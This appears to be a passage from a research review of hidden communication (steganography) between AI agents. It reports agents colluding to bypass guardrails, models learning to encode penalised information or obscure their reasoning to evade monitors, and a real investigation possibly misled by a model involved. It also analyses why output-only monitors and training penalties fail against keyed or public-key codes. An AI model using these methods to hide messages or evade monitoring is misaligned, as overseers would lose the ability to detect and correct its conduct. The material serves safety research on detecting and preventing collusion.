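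METR reported no steganography. This is fairly strong evidence that there was none on the main board, because the messages there were readable and the agents wrote openly about their plans in their reasoning. A search for agents manipulating that reasoning to fool the scorer found no cases. The evidence is weaker elsewhere, because none of METR's twelve searches of the transcripts looked specifically for messages hidden in innocent text, though one looked for communication outside the main board. METR also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts, and could not rule out that Sol had misled it.

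The investigation covered only part of what happened. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told Santos Paulo that OpenAI had given the outside investigators limited access and a "very tightly bracketed" scope. METR confirms in its account that the earlier message boards in training and the later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure were outside its remit. Outside investigators have therefore not checked whether agents hid any messages in either case.

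### Emergence AI's simulations

The Hugging Face attack developed over several days, while most tests of agents end much sooner. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) argues that such tests resemble exams, with one task, a clean setting and a score within minutes or hours, whereas autonomous systems may run for weeks or months. The researchers work at Emergence AI, which builds agents for businesses, and their platform lets many agents share a simulated world for long periods. CASE, which is also closer to an exam, can show that two models are able to pass a word in secret, but not whether agents with weeks to work together would ever try.

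In September 2026, Emergence AI reported eight simulations that tested how leading models handle cybersecurity threats. *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* (Angelo, 2026) reports that agents easily teamed up to get around safety restrictions and escape the limits placed on them. This finding concerns collusion and is not evidence of steganography, since it does not establish whether the agents hid their messages or sent them where nobody was reading. Agents can cooperate to evade a restriction in plain language, as OpenAI's did.

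## The intractability theorem, premise by premise

A company that finds its agents colluding can retrain them with a penalty for it. If the agents hide their messages, the penalty has to depend on something that reveals the hiding. Theorem 2 of *Secret Collusion*, by Motwani and colleagues, is about whether the agents' outputs can reveal it. A September 2024 post about the paper restates the theorem in plain words, saying that if the agents' common knowledge is large enough, or the trainer doesn't know what it is, then "it is generally intractable to suppress steganography outputs through black-box optimisation".

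Only the score is black-box. The trainer can change the weights. In the proof, an active monitor does this with gradient steps, which are small changes to each weight in the direction that improves the score.

The proof also lets the trainer know the payload M that the agent would want to send, an advantage that few real trainers would have. On the procurement platform, for example, the trainer could give an agent many different price floors and check whether its messages vary with them. Motwani and colleagues argue that the problem is hard even then.

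### The natural score

The obvious approach is to train the agent to minimise I(U;M), the mutual information between its messages and the payload. If this reaches zero, someone who reads only the messages learns nothing about the payload.

This score has a drawback even when there is no key. A supplier's bid normally depends on its costs, so an honest bid reveals something about the lowest price it would accept. An agent could reduce I(U;M) to zero only by ignoring its costs when it bids. The trainer therefore has to choose an M that the agent has no good reason to reveal.

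The larger problem is that the receiver has both the message and the shared knowledge K, so what it learns from the message is I(M;U|K). The chain rule for mutual information relates this to the trainer's score. It counts what U and K together reveal about M in two different orders:

I(M;U,K) = I(M;K) + I(M;U|K)

I(M;U,K) = I(M;U) + I(M;K|U)

If M and K are independent, I(M;K) is zero, and so

I(M;U|K) = I(M;U) + I(M;K|U)

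The last term cannot be negative, so I(M;U|K) is at least as large as I(M;U). The trainer is therefore minimising a lower bound on what the receiver learns, and reducing that bound doesn't guarantee that the receiver learns less.

The smallest example has one payload bit and one key bit, like the two coins described earlier, and a sender that transmits U = M XOR K:

| M | K | U | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
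| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

As with the coins, I(M;U) = 0 and I(M;U|K) = 1 bit. The trainer's score is perfect while the receiver reads everything.

Training on this score can even improve the hiding. Suppose the key bit is 0 nine times in ten. U then equals M nine times in ten, so I(M;U) is about 0.53 bits, while the receiver still gets the full bit. The agent can reduce its penalty by sending less, but also by making the key more evenly random, which doesn't reduce what the receiver learns. Under the payoffs used earlier, with a penalty of 6 for each bit of I(M;U), an agent scores 10 for honest work, 8 for sending the payload openly and 14 for sending it with an evenly random key.

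### Whether the payload and the key are independent

A freshly generated random pad is independent of the payload by construction. Other kinds of shared knowledge may not be. Suppose K is a memo that both agents have read, and the memo states the price floor. The receiver then learns nothing new from any message about the floor, so I(M;U|K) is zero, even if the sender states the floor openly and I(M;U) is high. In general,

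I(M;U|K) − I(M;U) = I(M;K|U) − I(M;K)

and the right-hand side can be negative when the key reveals something about the payload. This doesn't help the trainer much. It means that the natural score can be too high as well as too low, and I(M;U|K) is still the right measure of what the message adds to the receiver's knowledge.

An agent can also score zero without its messages looking innocent. If it openly sent pad-encrypted symbols, it would score zero, though any reader would notice them. A sensible trainer would add a penalty for text that differs from ordinary messages. This penalty would stop crude encryption but not the couplings described earlier, which leave the frequency of every ordinary message unchanged. This is why the proof focuses on agents that use perfectly secure steganography.

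### When the trainer doesn't know the key

The natural correction is to minimise I(M;U|K) instead. In the one-bit example, the trainer would sort the messages by the value of K and see that each group reveals M. Without the key it can't sort them, and the correlations between M and U in the two groups cancel out.

Guessing the key would take too long. There are 2¹²⁸ possible 128-bit pads, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and a computer that tested a trillion of them every second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. Each added bit doubles the number of pads, and Motwani and colleagues rely on this growth when they write that the shared knowledge could come from an exponentially growing space of one-time pads.

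The trainer doesn't need to search that space, though. It knows M and, by Kerckhoffs's principle, the encoding method, so it can extract the encrypted bits from a message and XOR them with M to get the pad. But this calculation produces a pad from any message. An honest agent's message would correspond to random bits, and XORing those with M would give an equally plausible pad. The trainer therefore can't tell a pad that the agents share from one that the calculation produced by chance, however much computing power it has.

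If the agents use the same pad twice, the trainer can calculate it from one message and test it on the next. An honest agent would pass a 128-bit test of this kind by chance only once in 2¹²⁸ attempts. Reusing the pad turns an impossible problem into a trivial one without changing the number of possible keys, so a large key space doesn't make a problem intractable by itself.

The number of possible keys matters when the agents stretch a short key with a pseudorandom generator. 128-bit keys can produce only 2¹²⁸ different long sequences, so the agents are safe only as long as the trainer can neither try every key nor find a shortcut.

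A large K is also no obstacle if the trainer knows it. A trainer that records which key the agents used in each run can give that key to a decoder along with the message, however many other keys were possible. The theorem's condition that the shared knowledge be large *or* unknown is therefore too broad. The key must be both unknown to the trainer and too unpredictable to guess.

It is less clear how often the key would be unknown during training. If the key is in the prompts, the trainer can usually read it, because the trainer supplied them. If it is in the weights, it is the same in every conversation, and the agents have to avoid reusing it. The agents in *Secret Collusion* have clocks, and Motwani and colleagues argue that a large enough network can compute pseudorandom numbers by itself when its inputs are sufficiently unique. This may let the agents avoid reuse, but the paper also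 describes storing pads and calculating the necessary functions as intrinsically hard for a model to learn or memorise. An unknown key is more plausible when the agents get it after training, for instance from a private text that the developer never sees.

### When the trainer knows everything the sender knows

The last step of the proof covers the case where the trainer does know K, but K includes a public key whose private counterpart only the receiver holds. The agents can then use the public-key steganography described earlier. Motwani and colleagues conclude that the agents can communicate even if the trainer minimises I(M;U|K) "to zero in practice".

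The words "in practice" are essential because the exact value is not zero. Suppose the sender encrypts one bit. Secure public-key encryption adds randomness, so each value of the bit has a vast number of possible ciphertexts. If decryption always works, no ciphertext can stand for both values. Someone with unlimited computing power could list every ciphertext the public key can produce for each value and look up the one the sender sent. The message and the public key therefore determine M, and I(M;U|K) is the full 1 bit.

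*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) gives the general reason. Mutual information allows for unlimited computation, including any needed for decryption, so encrypting a text doesn't change the text's mutual information with a label that someone wants to predict from it. (A fresh one-time pad is different, because nothing in the message or in public sources determines it.)

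Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that does take computing power into account. Let V be the set of prediction methods that an observer is able to use. For each method f, let f(m|u) be the probability it gives to payload m after reading message u. The observer's remaining uncertainty is the lowest average surprise that any of its methods can achieve:

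H_V(M|U) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(M|U)

The usable information is the reduction in this uncertainty that comes from reading the message:

I_V(U→M) = H_V(M) − H_V(M|U)

This is ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible method, but it can be much smaller if V contains only methods that run in a realistic time. Xu and colleagues use RSA encryption with a known public key as an example. The encrypted text has the same Shannon information as the original, but a practical reader can use almost none of it. In the one-bit case above, the usable information is about zero for the trainer and 1 bit for the receiver, whose methods include the private key.

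The proof therefore combines two failures. The trainer's score really is zero with a one-time pad, and the trainer lacks the key needed for a better one. With a public key, the better score is high, but the trainer can't calculate it.

Even without encryption, a trainer has to estimate mutual information from samples. Xu and colleagues point out that one common estimator can't exceed the logarithm of the batch size, which is 10 bits for a batch of 1,024. Another has a variance that grows at least exponentially with the true value. The ceiling does little harm here, since the trainer mainly wants to know whether any information is getting through. An estimate of zero is more dangerous, because the estimator may simply have failed to detect the code.

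### What "generally intractable" would have to mean

The claim is stronger in some statements than in others. In the abstract of the NeurIPS version, Motwani and colleagues report "limitations" in countermeasures including parameter optimisation. In an earlier version of the argument, the task is a hard learning problem and minimising I(M;U|K) "may be intractable". In *Secret Collusion* this has become "generally intractable", but none of these statements defines the term.

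Computer scientists usually call a problem intractable if no algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. They commonly support such a claim with either a lower bound on the number of steps any algorithm needs or a reduction, which shows that anyone who could solve the problem efficiently could also solve another that is believed to be hard, such as inverting a one-way function. The proof of Theorem 2 contains neither. It shows that one score misses keyed messages, and that the corrected score needs a key or computing power that the trainer may lack. This limits what the trainer can measure, but it does not establish how hard it is to train agents not to collude.

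Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, show what a more explicit result looks like. Their subject is filters, which are programs that block harmful prompts or outputs, so their theorems say nothing directly about collusion or training. But each one states its assumption and the filters to which it applies:

| What the filter checks | Secret that the filter lacks | Assumption | Filters that fail |
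|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | None | Time-lock puzzles exist | Those that run much faster than the model |
| Prompts | A short key shared by user and model | One-way functions exist | All that run in polynomial time |
| A single prompt | A one-time pad shared by user and model | None | All |
| Prompts | The model's private key | Public-key encryption exists | All that run in polynomial time |
| Outputs | None | Time-lock puzzles exist | All that run in polynomial time, even if slower than the model |

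A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but takes a set amount of computation to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. Because the conditions are explicit, a reader can see when a result does not apply. The first row, for example, does not cover a filter that runs as long as the model. The second, third and fourth rows use the same ingredients as Motwani and colleagues' proof, which suggests that someone could state parts of Theorem 2 just as precisely.

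These theorems prove only that some models exist that no such filter can protect, and Ball and colleagues constructed those models for the proofs. They admit that the models' behaviour may be contrived, but point out that weaknesses which first looked artificial have led to real attacks, including the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in an Ethereum contract. The same doubt applies to Theorem 2, since agents that can communicate undetectably may exist in principle without training ever producing them.

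### Limiting entropy without knowing the key

The proof defeats one score and a corrected version of it. Other scores are possible, and some of them also depend on outputs alone.

One follows from a simple inequality. A message can't reveal more than its own entropy, whatever the receiver knows:

I(M;U|K) ≤ H(U|K) ≤ H(U)

This holds for both one-time pads and public keys, however much computing power the receiver has. A trainer that limits the entropy of the agent's messages therefore limits the hidden channel without knowing K. If an agent must confirm each delivery with one of eight approved sentences, each confirmation can carry at most 3 bits, and a 30-bit price floor would take at least ten confirmations. If there is only one approved sentence, the wording can carry no hidden information. The trainer can enforce such limits with a score calculated entirely from outputs, so at least one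 kind of black-box optimisation can suppress hidden messages without the key. Taken literally, the theorem is false unless "generally" excludes such cases.

The cost is that entropy also makes messages useful. An agent that reports which of 1,000 products has sold out needs about 10 bits to do so. A better target is the entropy that remains once the message's proper content is fixed. If T stands for the facts that the message is supposed to convey, then

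I(M;U|K,T) ≤ H(U|T)

The trainer could hold T constant, vary the payload and everything else in the prompt, and penalise the agent whenever its message changes. The agent could still name any product, but it would have only one way of naming each. This works well for routine confirmations but badly when the content requires judgement, such as recommending one of several good suppliers, because no one can say in advance which message the agent should send.

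Setting the model's temperature to zero would not have the same effect. The model would then always give the same reply to the same prompt, but the payload is part of the sender's prompt, so the reply could still depend on it. U also has to include everything the receiver can observe, because an agent with a single approved sentence could still convey information by choosing when to send it.

### A copy of the model as a test receiver

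The trainer can sometimes use a key without knowing what it is. Motwani and colleagues note that if the agents have identical weights, and their instructions include this fact, then anything in those weights can count as common knowledge. But in that case the trainer has the weights too, so it can run a copy of the model as a test receiver, show it the sender's messages, and penalise the sender whenever the copy guesses the payload better than chance.

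This gives a lower bound on I(M;U|K). Suppose M has four equally likely values, so its entropy is 2 bits, and the copy always gives the true value a probability of 0.95. Its average surprise is −log₂ 0.95, or about 0.07 bits, so the sender must have conveyed at least 1.93 bits. If the copy's best prediction is to give each value a probability of 0.25, the bound is zero.

A bound of zero does not prove honesty, because the copy may fail to decode a message that the real receiver could. It may not try, or it may lack something the real receiver has, such as a private prompt or a key the agents created during their conversation. To read the codes that Dineen and colleagues' agents learned, a trainer would have needed to copy the receiver's history as well as the model.

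Whether the method can be used also depends on who does the training. If two suppliers rent the same model, its developer has the weights but perhaps not the suppliers' prompts. The procurement platform's operator may have neither. The method is most useful to a company that runs both agents itself and keeps complete records.

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* proposes a related comparison between how much a message improves the receiver's decisions and how much it improves those of a trusted model that has similar abilities but doesn't know the code. A gap between the two suggests hidden content. Because this measure depends on what the agents do with a message, it can reveal a hidden payload even when the message is statistically indistinguishable from ordinary text. The proof of Theorem 2 covers scores computed from the messages alone,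 so it doesn't apply to this measure.

The theorem doesn't apply to scores based on activations either, but that is no evidence that such scores would work. *Secret Collusion* warns that someone could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, and that a monitor might be unable to find it even with full access to the weights.

### Agents that have not yet learned a scheme

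The one-time-pad step of the proof concerns agents that "have been trained to use perfectly-secure steganography". Most developers would start training against collusion before their agents had learned to do this, and the proof does not show whether those agents would ever learn it.

Extending the one-bit example shows why this is uncertain. Suppose a sender transmits M openly, and the trainer begins to penalise I(M;U). The sender responds by applying the key K to a random half of its messages, without marking which. The receiver is now right only 75% of the time, because it makes no mistakes when K is 0 and the two kinds of message are identical, but has to guess when K is 1. I(M;U) has fallen from 1 bit to 0.19.

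Now suppose the sender had instead moved towards honesty by replacing a random half of its messages with coin tosses. The receiver would again be right 75% of the time, and the trainer's score would again be 0.19 bits. Up to the halfway point, the two paths give the same penalty and the same accuracy, so if the agents' reward depends on accuracy, nothing in training favours one over the other. Past halfway, the receiver's accuracy climbs back to 100% with the key but falls to 50% with coin tosses. Agents that happen to get past halfway with a key therefore have a strong reason to continue, but the score neither helps them get that far nor prevents it.

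The trainer can also give the agents keys of its own choosing, calculate I(M;U|K) directly, and penalise every hidden message it finds. An agent trained this way might learn not to send hidden messages at all, even with keys the trainer has never seen, or it might learn only to avoid the keys the trainer supplied. Theorem 2 can't be used to determine which is more likely, because it concerns what the trainer can measure, and the answer depends on how the agent behaves when the trainer can't measure its hidden messages.

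Motwani and colleagues describe two possible aims of such training, which are to reduce the agent's ability to use steganography and to make it more likely to obey instructions that forbid it. They hold that both are hard learning problems. But a trainer could teach obedience using only cases where violations are visible, and the agent might then also obey in cases where violations are hidden. The argument from mutual information doesn't rule this out, and only experiments can show whether it happens.

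### The strongest statement that survives

A narrower claim than Theorem 2 has a complete proof. Suppose two agents share a fresh one-time pad that the trainer lacks, and couple the encrypted payload perfectly to their ordinary messages. Their messages then have exactly the same distribution as those of honest agents, whatever the payload. Any score the trainer calculates from the messages has the same average for colluding and honest pairs, even if the trainer knows M and has unlimited computing power. A larger penalty therefore makes no difference, as in the payoff model.

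If the match is imperfect, the result weakens gradually. The total variation distance, δ, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of messages. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* states that any black-box test that flags a share q of innocent messages can flag at most q + δ of those with hidden content. Likewise, in training, if the penalty for a message lies between 0 and L, the colluders lose at most Lδ more per message than honest agents do.

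In the earlier example, hiding a payload raised the share of replies that begin with "We" from 50% to 60%, so δ is 0.1. If collusion is worth 4 to each agent, the penalty L must exceed 40 before honesty has the higher expected reward. Honest agents would then receive that penalty on half of their replies. Training would probably teach both pairs to stop beginning replies with "We", and the colluders could then keep hiding messages in the new style.

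The claim also extends to agents that stretch a short key or use public-key steganography, provided that the trainer's score can be computed in a realistic time. This case has the kind of reduction that Theorem 2 lacks. Suppose the score lies between 0 and 1, and each message is flagged with a probability equal to its score. The difference between the colluders' and the honest agents' flagging rates then equals the difference between their average scores. If that difference were more than negligible, the score would be an efficient detector of hidden messages. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn's proof, and von Ahn and Hopper's for public keys, show that such a detector would break the cryptography these methods rely on.

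Therefore, no practical score based on messages alone can favour honest agents over colluders who already have a secure scheme and the keys it needs, and who send messages with the same distribution as the honest agents. Such a score can still change that distribution for both honest and colluding pairs and leave less room for a payload. It can also affect whether agents acquire a secure scheme.

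## What happens when models are trained against their outputs

Agents that are penalised for sharing information openly may stop sharing it or learn to share it in code. Theorem 2 doesn't predict which will happen, and experiments since 2024 have produced both outcomes. Codes tend to appear when the agents also earn a reward that depends on the information they are penalised for mentioning.

### Rewarding information while penalising its mention

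Mathew, Matthews and colleagues (2024) created this conflict for communicating language models in *Hidden in Plain Text*, which has since passed peer review. The models could earn more reward by passing on certain information, but an overseer penalised them for doing so openly. The researchers used both reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely, and an in-context version, in which the weights stay fixed and the model learns from a record of its earlier attempts and scores. Hidden signalling emerged under each method, and it could survive both a monitor that read the messages and a model that paraphrased them. The researchers created the pressure to hide through the reward and the penalty, but the models developed the signals themselves.

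The same conflict can arise when one model works in several steps, because it sends messages to itself. In one task in *MONA* (2025), a model that processed loan applications learned through ordinary reinforcement learning to encode information to evade a monitor. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* describes a similar experiment with Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model. The model summarised an application, then had to predict the decision from its summary alone. In the training data, lenders always rejected English applicants and accepted Welsh ones, but the model lost points for mentioning nationality. Predictions based on income and expenses would have been right 70% of the time, but the trained model was right about 90% of the time because the tone of its summaries conveyed the nationality.

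This signal was hidden only from a check for particular words. The original Qwen model could extract at least as much from the summaries as the trained one, so the penalty had changed how the information was expressed without hiding it from any capable reader. Each summary also conveyed at most one bit about nationality, so this method is far from the couplings and keys that perfect security requires.

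The researchers designed the penalty in these experiments, but developers may create one by accident. The *MONA* researchers later saw hidden signalling in the loan task even without any penalty from a monitor. They suspect that ordinary safety training caused it.

Motwani and colleagues also include a small case study, which they describe as initial work. They fine-tuned models (trained existing models further) using a reward to teach them to encode and decode hidden messages. The study supports the view that models can learn such schemes without anyone demonstrating them. Whether a penalty can make a model give up a scheme is a separate question. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

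### Penalising what a model writes as it reasons

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is called a chain of thought. Developers can monitor this text for signs of bad intentions, and may be tempted to penalise what they find. Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, tested what such a penalty does. They rewarded models for correct answers and subtracted points for forbidden words in the reasoning:

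reward = task score − penalty for forbidden words

In the first task, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters multiplied numbers and lost points for writing the usual multiplication sign. It switched to another way of writing the same operation. The researchers extended the list of forbidden terms twice, eventually to about 70, and each time the model found an alternative. A person could still easily follow the working.

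The second task was to track which side of a coin was up after a series of flips, without naming either side. In one of three training runs, the model replaced the two names with arbitrary symbols and answered correctly 98% of the time. To check that the model was using the symbols, the researchers inserted the same first symbol in every problem. Accuracy fell to about 55%, close to the 50% expected by chance, because the inserted symbol was often wrong and the model carried the error forward. Each symbol therefore conveyed one bit that the model needed later.

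In the third task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about characters in stories and lost points for using certain names. It learned to replace them with nicknames or neutral nouns, for example, and almost immediately did the same with names it had never seen in training. It had therefore learned a general habit of avoiding names rather than a list of substitutes, although its use of real names settled at an intermediate level instead of disappearing. Skaf and colleagues worry that a harmless-looking penalty, such as one on swearing, could teach a model to hide more serious things, but their experiment showed generalisation only from some names to others.

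The researchers created most of the pressure and blocked the easiest ways to avoid it. In the coin task, a very short response lost two points and a correct answer earned one, so the model could not simply stop writing. The penalties began only after the model had time to learn the task. Even so, in two of the three runs the model failed to find a solution that earned the full reward. Training went faster when the researchers mixed in examples of successful codes or told the model which substitutes to use, so the main obstacle was probably discovering a code rather than using one.

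In related work from 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI reported that training a model against a monitor of its chain of thought taught it to obscure the reasoning that the monitor penalised, while the bad behaviour continued. But Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, point out that nobody showed that the remaining text encoded the hidden reasoning. The model may have carried out the missing steps internally without writing them in any form, in which case the penalty made its reasoning unreadable without creating a code.

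### Newer models and harder tasks

Schulz and colleagues tested newer models and separated two skills that earlier work often combined. One is hiding a message the model already has. The other is using hidden text as a scratchpad, reading back each concealed result to calculate the next.

Researchers trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from 2026, to hide five binary values in its answer to an unrelated maths question. The prompt gave the model an encoding scheme. The reward rose with the share of values a program could decode, and fell as the monitor, GPT-5-mini, rated the answer more suspicious.

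When the prompt supplied the values, the model encoded them almost perfectly after about a hundred training steps. When it had to calculate each value from the previous one, it reached only 69% accuracy after 760 steps, where guessing would give 50%. It usually got the first value right but did little better than chance from the third onwards. The pattern was the same when the model designed its own scheme. Schulz and colleagues suggest that hidden reasoning is hard because the model must decode, calculate, encode and write a sensible answer all at once.

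Learning the hidden calculation became much easier when the visible task involved many arbitrary choices. In a packing puzzle, the model could try combinations of items in any order, and it learned to track nine hidden values perfectly within about twenty training steps. The researchers then stopped rewarding the encoding and rewarded only the final result of the hidden calculation. The 35-billion-parameter model stayed at chance, but a related model with 397 billion parameters reached 100% by step 30. The larger model had adopted the encoding scheme in its prompt because the scheme helped it get the answer.

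These results are more reassuring about chains of thought than about messages between agents. An agent that already knows its employer's price floor doesn't need to do hidden calculations. It only has to send the number covertly, which models learned to do quickly. At five bits per answer, a 30-bit price floor would take six answers. However, the experimenters asked for the hidden messages and rewarded them directly, so the study measures what models can learn, not how likely they are to start sending such messages by themselves. The monitor also stayed the same throughout training, so the model had a fixed target.

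### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Models can also pass on hidden information without being rewarded for it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything other than numbers and trained a second model, the student, on the rest. The student often came to prefer owls too. The effect was reliable with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and less consistent with smaller open ones.

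Cloud and colleagues explain this by the two models' shared starting weights. A very simple model shows the idea. Suppose a model's output for an input x is w·x, where w is its list of weights, and that teacher and student both start at w₀. The trait moves the teacher's weights to w₀ + d. If the student takes a training step of size η to bring its output closer to the teacher's, its weights change by

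Δw = η(d·x)x

To see whether this is in the teacher's direction, multiply it by d:

d·Δw = η(d·x)²

This can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the trait, whatever x is about. If the student instead starts from different weights w₁, a second term appears:

d·Δw = η(d·x)² + η[(w₀ − w₁)·x](d·x)

The second term can be positive or negative, and it can easily outweigh the first if the models differ a lot. Real language models are far from linear, and Cloud and colleagues' argument holds only under certain conditions.

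Later experiments mostly support the importance of a shared base model, though it is not an absolute requirement. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied what teacher and student had in common. They used Pythia models, which are small enough to train repeatedly from scratch, and counted how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did:

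| What teacher and student shared | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The values in the last two rows are too high to be due to chance, but the typical effect is tiny. Other researchers found no transfer between larger models from different families. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports none between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill instead of a preference. A Qwen3.6 teacher that was good at counting letters answered unrelated questions, and a student of the same model improved at counting letters after training on the answers. But a student from Nvidia's Nemotron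 family scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

The shared weights work somewhat like a key, since the same list of numbers can change one model's preferences and have almost no effect on another's. However, models that shared only part of their history still passed on a weaker version of the trait, whereas half of a cryptographic key is normally useless. The signal is also not perfectly hidden in Cachin's sense. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher had used each number. In Pythia models, the random numbers still produced 40–92% of the original effect, so a monitor that knew the normal frequencies could have noticed a difference. In OLMo models they produced only 5–36%, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which shuffling the numbers destroyed the signal.

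Subliminal learning is not secret collusion, because the teacher gains nothing from passing on its trait and the student doesn't decode a message. The student changes because a developer trains it on thousands of examples, so two deployed agents with fixed weights could not communicate this way. The channel is also slow. A typical experiment uses 10,000 number sequences to convey one favourite animal out of ten, or about 3.3 bits. Subliminal learning is more relevant to how agents might acquire shared knowledge. A company that trains new agents on the output of old ones could pass on habits that filters did not remove. These might include habits of wording that help agents understand each other, though these experiments did not test that.

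Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. They also found that the student's context matters. One student mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers when the system prompt (its standing instructions) was the same as in training, but in only 1% when the prompt was different.

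Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) corrected part of this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They adjusted the learning rate separately for each size of addition and found that the smallest addition transferred the trait best. After training on 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest addition named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights could all change. Penalties that kept the student's weights close to their starting values, which developers often use to prevent unwanted side effects, also strengthened the effect. With much more data, full fine-tuning also transferred the trait, so the effect is not just a by-product of LoRA.

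### Training that reduces hidden signalling

The most direct success came from removing the reward for hidden information instead of penalising the information. *MONA* did this with a training method called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an early step that leads to a high reward later, so it also strengthens a coded loan summary that leads to a correct decision. MONA's method scores each step only on its immediate result and on an overseer's judgement of whether it looks like a good step. The models still tried multi-step strategies for exploiting the reward, but training did not reinforce them.

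In the earlier payoff model, MONA sets the sender's gain from collusion to zero, so it can work even if the monitor never catches a hidden message. With two agents, the trainer would have to avoid rewarding the sender for what the receiver later achieves. The agents would then also lose the reward for useful cooperation that the overseer did not foresee. *MONA* reports that when the overseer has poor foresight, agents must look further ahead to perform well, which brings back the incentive to cheat. The method would probably do little about a code the agents already have, since the overseer would approve an innocent message and a perfectly disguised one equally.

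Existing safety training has some effect too. Schulz and colleagues had to leave Anthropic's Claude models out of most of their prompting experiments because they often refused to hide messages. The same models did not refuse in the packing puzzle, although the prompt asked for the same kind of concealment. This is weak evidence that obedience learned from visible violations carries over to hidden ones when the request is recognisable, but less so when the request looks like part of a game.

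An older method addresses the conventions themselves. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) wanted agents that could cooperate with strangers in Hanabi, a card game in which players give each other limited hints. Agents that practise only with each other tend to develop ungrounded conventions. Off-belief learning trains each agent as if all earlier moves came from a fixed, known policy, such as choosing at random, and future moves will come from the agent's own policy. A random player's choice of hint reveals nothing about its intentions, so the agent learns to rely only on what the hint literally establishes.

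If this were applied to the two warehouse agents described earlier, the receiver would assume that the sender had chosen between "Noted, thanks" and "Thanks, noted" at random. It would then learn nothing about the shelf from the word order, so the sender would have no reason to use a code.

This is harder in language than in Hanabi. Hanabi's rules force every hint to be true, so even a random hint is informative. Language has no such rule, so a receiver that assumed messages were random would ignore even a plain report like "the shelf is full". The trainer would need a fixed policy that reports the facts honestly and varies its wording independently of anything secret, which is close to already having a model of innocent messages. Hu and colleagues tested their method on a toy problem and Hanabi, not on language models. The method also shapes agents only during training, while Dineen and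 colleagues' agents developed their codes afterwards.

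## Detecting hidden messages from outside and from inside the models

Agents can develop a code after training, so an operator also needs to detect hidden messages while the agents are running. Some operators can see only what the agents send and do, while others can also read the models' activations.

### What the messages alone can establish

*Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* examines how much an outside monitor could establish with nearly complete information. In its example, a personal assistant runs on a user's device, can read the user's health records, and delegates routine tasks to an agent in the cloud. The monitor's information includes every message between the two, the exact probability of each possible message, how an honest assistant would behave, and how common each kind of private record is. Because the probabilities are exact, they don't have to be estimated from a small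 sample. The monitor isn't told which record lay behind any particular message, because that would disclose the information it is supposed to protect.

This one gap leaves the leakage undetermined. Let S be the private state and Z the message. The monitor knows the distribution of each, but many joint distributions fit both. These are the couplings described earlier, and each corresponds to a sender that the monitor can't rule out. The mutual information I(S;Z) can therefore have any value from zero to

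G = H(S) + H(Z) − min H(S,Z)

where the minimum is over all couplings of S and Z.

Suppose S is a fair bit, and the assistant sends message a with probability 2/3 and message b with probability 1/3. An assistant that ignores S leaks nothing. The most revealing assistant with the same message frequencies behaves like this:

| | a | b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| S = 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| S = 1 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
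| Total | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

Message b now means that S is certainly 1. Message a leaves a 3/4 chance that S is 0, which is 0.811 bits of uncertainty. Since a arrives two thirds of the time, the average remaining uncertainty is 2/3 × 0.811 ≈ 0.541 bits, and the leakage is 1 − 0.541 = 0.459 bits. An assistant that mixes the two behaviours can leak any amount in between. The monitor sees the same frequencies in every case, so it can conclude only that the leakage is between 0 and 0.459 bits. The range shrinks to a single value only if the private state or the message is certain in advance.

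The range grows faster than the number of rounds. With two independent bits and two messages, the upper limit is 1.099 bits if the assistant receives each bit just before it writes, and 1.394 bits if it has both from the start. Both limits are more than twice the one-round figure of 0.459 bits.

Watching the receiver doesn't narrow the range, because a receiver with fixed behaviour acts only on the message. Knowing the right answer to the task may not help either. Suppose the assistant has to send each incident report to one of 16 destinations, and its message contains the destination and one extra bit. An honest assistant sets that bit at random, while a leaking one copies a private bit into it. Both choose every destination correctly, and the extra bit is 1 half the time in both cases. A monitor that knew the private bits could tell the two apart, unless the sender and receiver also shared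 a secret key.

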